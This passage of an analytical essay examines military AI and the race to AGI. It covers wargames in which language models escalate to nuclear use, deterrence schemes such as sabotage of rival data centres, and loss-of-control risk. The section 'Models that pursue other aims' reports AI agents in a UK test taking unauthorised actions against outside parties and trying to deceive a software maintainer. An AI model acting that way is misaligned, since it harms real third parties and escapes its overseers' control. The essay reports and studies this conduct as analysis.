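| Asking the model to weigh its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Making its answers less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking it to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, the model never used nuclear weapons. The countries still became more aggressive as the game went on, but by the last day their average score was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

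This is good evidence that the early results depended heavily on how the researchers set up the models. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model in one scenario, which did not begin with a crisis. They chose a model with little safety training to make the test of their prompts hard. Yet its starting score was lower than the averages Rivera and colleagues reported in the same scenario for GPT-4 (9.78) and GPT-3.5 (20.87). If the scores are comparable, the test was not as hard as Elbaum and Panter intended. They also acknowledge that their set-up did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, which matters because a commander who thinks a cautious model is losing the war may delete the cautious prompt.

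*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models under more pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the change.

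At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The models often went further, as these shares of each model's games show:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model ever used any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

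GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most. In games without a deadline, it showed restraint, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games, and lost every match against the other two models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its matches. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, anyone who had watched only the games without a deadline would have judged GPT-5.2 to be the safe model.

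Payne didn't try cautious prompts, so his results do not refute Elbaum and Panter. But his results show that a test in calm conditions may reveal little about how a model will behave in a crisis. A fair comparison would give Payne's models a de-escalation prompt and then a deadline.

Experiments like these can disprove a general claim that a model is safe by showing that it escalates under particular conditions, but they cannot show how often AI would escalate a real crisis. Payne's models had complete authority over their countries, each game ended with a winner, and his instructions described one of the two leaders as a risk-taker. A real leader would probably hear from generals and diplomats as well as a model, and would have time to reject the model's advice. But Rivera and colleagues feared that busy officials would come to approve a model's suggestions with little thought, leaving the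 model in charge in practice.

It also matters whether people would do any better, and Payne's study has no human players for comparison. But an article for the Carnegie Council (2024), by researchers who had also worked on the experiment with eight countries, described a separate study in which some models seemed more prone to escalate than human decision-makers.

### Models that pursue other aims

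In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, AI agents took unauthorised action against people or organisations outside the test in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to compromise a real software project and deceive its maintainer. The attempts failed, and the technical report quoted by Willison (2026) says that AISI knew of no harm.

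One innocent explanation is that the models mistook the outside world for part of the exercise. That may well account for four separate incidents that Anthropic found in its own evaluations, where the instructions described a simulation without internet access but a faulty set-up had connected Claude to the open internet. The British case looks worse, since AISI described the behaviour as "novel and potentially deceptive", according to Dunton. Even when a model makes this mistake, it is still attacking real people.

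The models were probably taking a shortcut in the task they had been set, as Eckersley's boat did when it collected points, but their shortcut involved a stranger's project. This explanation does not require them to have been hostile to anyone.

The testers had removed the safeguards that come with public versions of these models, so the incident is a poor guide to how an ordinary chatbot behaves. It may be a better guide to military use, because a military that wants to use AI for cyberattacks would also have to remove the safeguards that prevent them.

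The incident also bears on whether militaries should limit their uses of AI or not build it at all. Eckersley's advice to keep AI out of targeting and command would reduce the risk from errors, subversion and accidental escalation, since those failures do the most damage when AI controls weapons or informs decisions about them. But that advice would not have prevented what happened at AISI, where nobody had deployed the model for anything. A state project to build more capable models would have to run many such tests, and pressure from a race would make it more likely to skip precautions.

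The companies that build the models also worry about unintended aims, or misalignment. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 examined misalignment as one of three ways AI could cause a catastrophe, alongside automated AI research and the production of chemical and biological weapons. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has also studied misalignment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their own companies.

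A military that let AI agents work on its own networks would run the same kind of risk. Secrecy would make it harder for an outside group such as METR to check the agents.

### Whether militaries already manage danger well

Armed forces have handled dangerous machines for generations, some of them very well. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, acknowledges the excellent safety records of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. Scholars call such bodies high-reliability organisations, whose members learn from failures, defer to whoever knows most, and let experienced people on the spot depart from procedure. The case against militaries building general-purpose AI would be much weaker if the Pentagon ran its AI the way the Navy runs its submarines.

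*Machine Failing* argues that the military's record with software is worse, because contractors usually write the code and its users see it too late to change the design. In the Gulf War of 1991, a timing error that grew as the computer ran caused a Patriot battery to miss an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

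Experts disagree about how much software was to blame when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, accepts the investigators' conclusion that the ship's system worked as designed and that its operators, underprepared for such conditions, misread ambiguous signals under stress. *Machine Failing* traces the disaster to design choices. Both explanations may be right, and neither is reassuring about general-purpose AI. A submarine crew keeps the same reactor for years, but operators of AI will have little time to learn a model's weaknesses if the Pentagon meets its target of fielding new models within 30 days of release.

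*Machine Failing* describes a more hopeful example. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the US Air Force used software that developers kept revising with its users, and this approach seems to have reduced the risk of accidents. Commercial AI companies are used to working this way. But when a soldier complains, they can change a screen layout or a prompt more easily than the underlying model, which they have trained mainly for civilians.

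The reply also depends on whether the Pentagon is taking the care it could. In 2025 Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts from the office that oversees the testing of new weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office had 173 weapons programmes to oversee, and its remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

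In October 2026 the GAO reported on the Pentagon's use of AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, and its Responsible AI Division was supposed to help make them safe and trustworthy. The division had filled three of its ten posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, and that the council coordinating this work had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

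The auditors also questioned officials from ten AI projects, some of them at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said they had identified risks in using their system in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent 378, and an empty post does not prove that any particular system is unsafe. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendation to address the staff shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October. Its AI office had told the auditors it was unlikely to fill the vacancies.

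## The argument that racing for it defeats its own purpose

A government might accept the risks of theft and loss of control if it expected a large enough advantage. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that countries with superintelligence would have complete dominance over those without it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this claim for the sake of argument and conclude that it is a reason not to race. If superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, they argue, rivals have good reason to attack whoever is about to build it, losing control of it would be fatal, and the people who command it could overthrow the democracy the project was meant to defend.

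This is an internal critique, meaning it uses only what supporters of the race already believe. Its first assumption is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. This would require a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual increase, and a way to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from retaliating. Its second assumption is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival, a view of states that scholars call defensive realism. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, and many experts doubt the first.

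Katzke and Futerman confine their argument to superintelligence, because a country could benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, in which case being first would matter less. They do not object to the United States trying to keep a general lead in technology, and their argument does not cover the Pentagon's subscriptions to ChatGPT and Gemini.

### How the leader could lose

Nuclear powers avoid fighting each other largely because each could retaliate after an attack. If Chinese leaders believed that an American AI project would soon remove their ability to retaliate, they would have to either submit or stop the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think China might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, and gamble that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. In one war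 game about such a race, the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

The United States could try to avoid this danger by hiding the project, but the data centres would be enormous and use a great deal of electricity, and spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite wartime secrecy. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Katzke and Futerman also consider the possibility that China has not noticed what is at stake, but dismiss it because the United States would then have nobody to race against. That dismissal is too hasty, since an American government might want to finish before China noticed. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that more influential figures in China than in America seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

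China might also notice and still not attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to follow close behind, steal the results and put them to better use. A government that thinks this way has rejected the assumption that coming first is decisive, so Mueller's suggestion doesn't refute the internal critique. But if he is right, war is less likely. Mueller and three other RAND researchers list preventive war, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming too strong, among six ways AI could lead to conflict. They also say AI "probably won't" cause the next big war.

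The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make it both worse and more likely, though they don't estimate how likely it is. It would be worse because a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. It would be more likely because the system would probably have to improve extremely fast, perhaps by doing its own AI research, to gain a decisive lead over rivals' AI as well as their armies. Methods that had controlled a weaker version might then fail, with little time to find new ones.

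Supporters of a race can reply that a country with a long lead could slow down and spend the time on safety. But a longer lead also gives a rival more reason to attack. A shorter lead reduces that temptation but leaves less time for safety.

Researchers disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because she is most afraid of a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to general-purpose AI. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, answers that rivalry already makes companies cut corners, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. His point is more relevant here, because a military crash programme is unlikely to be open.

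The third danger is that, even if the United States won the race and kept control, a small group of officials or company executives would command something stronger than the army, the police and the intelligence agencies combined. A shorter version of the paper, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), asks how courts could enforce a ruling against such a group. Katzke and Futerman want any superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers can refuse an unlawful order. But working out those principles would take time and public debate, which a secret crash programme would not have.

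A superintelligence could presumably do the work of police and civil servants, so a president could use one to arrest senators or run government departments. Nuclear weapons can't do either, so it is not very reassuring that the United States has had them since 1945 without a coup.

A better objection is that the people who decide whether to race may be those who would gain this power. Katzke and Futerman count the end of democracy as a loss to the state, but an ambitious leader might welcome it. The danger to democracy also gives China's leaders no reason to hold back, though they might worry that whoever ran their project would turn on the Communist Party.

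### The game

Even if racing is bad for everyone, each side might still find it the best choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma instead, a game in which each side prefers joint restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, where a higher number is better:

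| One side's choice | Payoff if the other side restrains | Payoff if the other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Each side does better by restraining if the other restrains (10 against 2) and by racing if the other races (1 against 0). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and both sides prefer mutual restraint.

Their table shows both players' payoffs in each cell, and it matches their description only if the first number belongs to the player who chooses the column. The first number usually belongs to the player who chooses the row. Read that way, the table would give a lone restrainer 2 and a lone racer 0, so restraint would always be best and there would be no dilemma.

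Suppose that one side thinks the other will restrain with probability *p*. Its expected payoffs are:

- from restraint, 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*
- from racing, 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Restraint is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above 1/9 (about 11 percent). Katzke and Futerman don't calculate this figure, and say only that there is "some critical level" of trust below certainty. With these payoffs, a government could believe that its rival was probably cheating and still do better by holding back. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could survive even if verification were far from perfect.

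However, the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is *T* instead of 2, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above 1/(11 − *T*). At *T* = 9, a government needs to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back. At *T* = 10, the two choices are equal even if the government is certain of this. Above 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

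Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on a government preferring a world in which nobody races to one in which it races alone. A government that cares only about surviving would prefer this, because dominating a rival that has already agreed to hold back adds danger without making the government much safer, but one that wants supremacy for its own sake might not. When supporters of a race write about complete dominance, they sound as though they want more than survival.

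The result also depends on the payoff for restraining alone. In the table it is only one point worse than a joint race, yet a defensive realist is supposed to regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If that outcome is worth −90 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only when 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) > 1 + *p*, so a government would need to be about 92 percent confident that its rival will also show restraint, which would require very good verification.

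Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples also calls for much more trust than 11 percent. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it abstains, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China controls the system. A government that wants only to survive builds because 10 percent is the smaller risk, even though it is also gambling with everyone else's lives.

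In this example, abstaining would be safer only if the United States were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the example leaves out the risks of war and of a coup. If those raised the total risk of building to 30 percent, the threshold would fall to 70 percent, and the United States would abstain at the original odds. But a government that badly wants to build will be tempted to estimate those risks low.

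### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that rivals would intervene, but think that this could keep the peace. They argue that a country close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling training runs, then with open cyberattacks, and if necessary by bombing data centres. Since every country can foresee this, none makes a serious bid for dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They insist that they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

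The two papers are closer than they seem. Katzke and Futerman want a treaty and reject the idea that enforcing it would require airstrikes, but they suggest that fear of war might be "enforcement enough". The difference is that under MAIM, governments would prepare for sabotage and openly threaten it.

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the MAIM argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

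- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. The same estimates give a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Both figures rest on one researcher's guesses, but any argument for MAIM that relies on the first also has to account for the second.

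Critics first object that the threat is not believable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks are easier, but they may not delay a determined opponent for long. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in few places, and adds that China might plant hidden flaws in American models or claim to have done so. Either would make the Pentagon afraid to use them.

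It is also unclear when a country should attack. A missile launch is a definite event, but AI improves gradually, and a country could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals' progress is harder to observe than supporters of MAIM admit. Vague limits can still deter. Delaney points out that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is probably more careful as a result. That works when a mistake means losing one jet, but misjudging the limit on data centres could start a war between nuclear powers.

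Mazarr thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side would always have enough weapons left to retaliate, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first, using uncertain intelligence, against an opponent who may soon be able to block the attack. This is probably the most damaging objection to MAIM, because better spying would reduce the uncertainty but not the pressure to act early.

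MAIM also conflicts with the effort to stop models from spreading. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it. The paper does not use RAND's five levels, but its description fits level 3, roughly where OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly are. Delaney therefore advises anyone who prefers MAIM to a race not to pursue level 5. But foreign spies who can sabotage a project can also steal its weights.

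If companies did make their projects secure, MAIM might become more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence in principle but warns that if covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) nevertheless argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less reason to attack it. Which is right depends on how frightened the rival is. A mildly worried government will give up if an attack looks unlikely to succeed, but one that expects to be conquered may use a bigger weapon.

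*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to critics in AI Frontiers, argues that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly invent weapons that undermined nuclear deterrence, so its rivals would have strong reasons to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone approved. This is a good answer to people who think nobody would attempt sabotage, but a weaker one to Mazarr, who worries that someone would.

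### Reassurance from the leader

A leading country could also try to make its rivals less afraid. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince others that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that made doing so easy. Their restraint differs from the restraint in the game above because the United States would keep building powerful AI and only promise not to use it for conquest.

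But an aggressive country would make the same promise. In one of their models, a country that breaks its word gains *V* from dominating its rival and suffers a penalty *m*, such as damage to its reputation. An aggressive country keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. Even if it plans to break the promise, it has good reason to make it, since the promise protects it from attack while it builds. The rival therefore can't infer the country's intentions from the promise, which works only if the penalty is large enough to restrain even an aggressor.

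Ordinary penalties would probably be too small, because a country that dominated the world would need a good reputation less. Spending money in advance to show goodwill doesn't help either, since an aggressor would spend it too. Patell and Guest also point out that intentions change. A peaceful president may have an aggressive successor, or may become aggressive when conquest looks easy.

They suggest measures that the United States could take soon, such as giving Congress more say over first strikes and instructing AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Others are much more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that its hosts could destroy them if it attacked anyone. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or a switch that cuts power to its own military data centres if it strikes first.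 All of these have obvious problems. An aggressor might seize the chips, or fool the weapons into detecting an attack, and rivals would have to be sure that the United States had no other weapons without such limits.

Still, the promise does not have to be completely convincing. In the model, the rival loses *c* if there is a war and a larger amount, *V*<sub>B</sub>, if it is dominated. If it thinks the chance of being dominated is *q*, it has reason to attack only when *qV*<sub>B</sub> > *c*. If domination would be four times as bad as war, the rival should hold back as long as *q* is below 25 percent. For domination to happen, a decisive advantage has to be possible, the United States has to be on course to get one, and it has to want to use it. A rival that thought each of these conditions had a 50 percent chance of being met, assuming the earlier ones were, would put *q* at 12.5 percent.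 Moderate reassurance could therefore prevent an attack if the rival was close to the threshold.

American officials are sending the opposite message. A Chinese planner could easily read Stanley's talk of "decisive military superiority" as a plan for conquest. Even if the government avoided a project of its own, commercial progress could still alarm China. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

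### The premises that carry the weight

People who doubt that superintelligence would be decisive can reject the internal critique, but they also lose the main reason for a crash programme. Such a programme would still carry some of the same dangers because, as Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought that an American project would disarm them, the United States could end up in a war over a project that gave it no decisive advantage.

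The more vulnerable premise is that a country which raced alone would end up worse off than if nobody had raced. The danger of war supports this premise only if rivals would attack. Delaney's estimates imply a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of effective Chinese attacks, and reassurance might lower it. The threat to democracy supports the premise only for leaders who would mind losing democracy. Loss of control is the only danger that threatens the winner whatever its rivals do and whatever its leaders want, so the argument depends most on how hard a superintelligence would be to control, which Katzke and Futerman deliberately leave open. An official who wants supremacy and puts the risk of losing control at 1 percent could reasonably reject their ranking of the outcomes, but one who puts it at 30 percent would need a very strong reason to race.

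Even if the ranking is right, it supports an agreement, not unilateral restraint. If a rival is certain to race, the payoff in the game is 1 for racing and 0 for holding back.

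## The case for building it

Supporters of a race usually argue that rivals would never hold back. The physicist Edward Teller said much the same about the hydrogen bomb. Supporters today add that a lead would leave more time for safety, that better intelligence would spare civilians, and that a military cannot defend itself against a technology it doesn't understand.

### Rivals will build it anyway

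Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect Russia and China to want "empowered military AI", meaning systems that make lethal decisions on their own. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations and may run short of recruits. Their rulers also fear an American lead and have to worry that their own soldiers might turn on them. These are good reasons to expect rivals to automate their armies but weaker reasons to expect them to build AGI, since a government short of recruits could make do with cheap drones.

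Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument about AGI itself in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought China's leaders had not yet noticed what was at stake but would make an all-out effort once they did. China could then outbuild the United States, because it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the whole US has. It could also steal what it lacked, and he thought a spy could pass on the most valuable training methods "in a one-hour call".

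That November, all 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, whose first recommendation was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for scarce goods. The Commission defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so it was asking for something close to superintelligence.

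Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, explained his reasoning in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said Americans should "assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and should not wait for their spies to report that China had pulled ahead. When Axios asked about loss of control, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. That answer does not address whether anyone could control it.

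Kuiken's rule about surprises would also justify an American programme whether or not China had one. If a Chinese official followed the same rule, both countries would start programmes without evidence that the other had one, and each programme would then give the other country that evidence.

### Abstention as "unilateral disarmament"

In May 2023, when some people wanted AI developers to pause for six months, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No", as Demarest (2023) reported in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*. This was well before the Pentagon gave three million people access to chatbots.

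The question came up again in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. On 23 September, hours before Xi Jinping was due in the United States, Stanley conceded that AI had risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, called AI a race that the United States cannot lose. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian account of Politico's reporting, also includes a reply from Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said that an AI that escapes control and breaks into other people's systems is as dangerous at the Pentagon as anywhere else.

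"Unilateral disarmament" makes the choice sound starker than it is. Disarmament means giving up weapons that one already has, whereas a slowdown would delay models that nobody has built yet. The proposals were also not all unilateral. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development. The bill would bind only the United States, but Sanders had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an agreement. Stanley's objection holds against the bill but not against an agreement that China kept.

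Hill and Gerras have a better answer to people who want an agreement, writing that "there is no seat at the arms control table without arms." They doubt that arms control can stop empowered military AI, but think it could prevent an arms race if the United States negotiated from strength. By that standard, though, the United States can already negotiate, because it has the leading AI companies and most of the world's AI computing power.

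Stanley also told his audience that the American technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead. If so, it could presumably slow down a little without losing its lead. But he may have meant that it will stay ahead only if it doesn't slow down, in which case much depends on how long the lead is.

### A lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner agrees with critics of the race that a close contest would be extremely dangerous. If the United States were two months ahead, it would rush through the period in which AI systems improve themselves, because any delay could let China overtake it. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a critical moment, or switch much of its computing power from making models more capable to making them safer. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for accepting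 rules on safety and proliferation.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty before that point is "fanciful". Arms control worked in the 1980s partly because each superpower had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a cheat who built a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI could bring dominance, a cheat would have much more to gain. In Katzke and Futerman's game, he thinks a state gains more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

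The argument depends on a longer lead than the United States seems to have. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the lead was six to twelve months, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He hoped to extend it. A country with a six-month lead would lose all of it during the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner suggests.

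The leader would also have to be willing to stop. Hegseth has ordered his department to put speed ahead of perfect alignment, and he seems unlikely to change his mind when victory is near. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews how the 2024 forecasts turned out and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and the plan to use a lead to work on safety relies on a forecast about politics.

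A long lead would frighten China too. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, and he offers the deal, with its promise of non-interference, partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. But as Patell and Guest showed, an aggressor would make the same promise.

### Sparing civilians and defending networks

Some supporters make a humanitarian argument. Soldiers often kill civilians because they don't know what they are shooting at. Better software might have stopped the crew of the *Vincennes* from shooting down an airliner. In the collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps hopes AGI could also prevent wars. It might trace how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics, or warn leaders that the other side would mistake a precaution for an attack.

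Whether better intelligence spares civilians depends on what commanders do with it. Suppose AI halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but also lets an army strike three times as many targets. The number of mistaken strikes then rises by half. When Stanley described Maven's work in the Iran campaign, he gave the number of targets struck, which doesn't show how many were wrong. The humanitarian argument supports using AI to check targets much better than it supports using AI to find more of them.

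There is firmer evidence that armed forces need to understand advanced AI to defend themselves. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force ordered its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then told them within a month that they could disregard the order for now. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) had argued that finding and patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. They argued this even though their department was in a public feud with the company.

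An attacker with a similar model could find the same weaknesses, so a military that refused to use such models would be vulnerable. But the NSA got what it needed from a company, so its experience supports access to the best commercial models, not particularly a state project to build something more powerful.

### Whether the advantage would be decisive

Such a project makes sense mainly if AGI or superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner compares this advantage to the American-led coalition's in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because a billion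 automated scientists would do decades of military research in that time.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome those too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

Some military writers go further. Zweibelson's article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Marine Corps University Press, calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon and urges the "Free World" to win the race. But it opens with an imagined future in which the American AGI takes control of US defences in May 2030 and the Chinese AGI responds within hours. In this scenario, the two destroy nearly all advanced technology, and neither country is sure who won.

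The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a superintelligence would be very unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. A threatened country has many cheap ways to respond. It can:

- disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks
- build decoys
- choose its plans by tossing coins, which no intelligence can predict
- smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs

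Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

The attacker, meanwhile, has to succeed against nearly every weapon at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 nuclear weapons, that a surprise attack destroys each with a probability of 99 percent, and that missile defences stop 90 percent of those that survive. Each weapon then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. Even with defences far better than any that exist, a president would be accepting a one in ten chance of losing a city. Fearon adds that the president could not know the odds, because nobody can rehearse such an attack.

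He also doubts that enormous economic growth would help much. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons have made it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He says a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

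Weisiger's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar case about conventional war. A good general avoids being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 looks brilliant in hindsight, but the Allies could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

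Enemies also adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. Any system that gave one army a clear advantage would become the other's main target, so its owner would have to keep replacing it, and could do so only as fast as factories allowed. Winning battles may also not be enough to achieve political aims. The United States had more than enough military strength to defeat its enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted.

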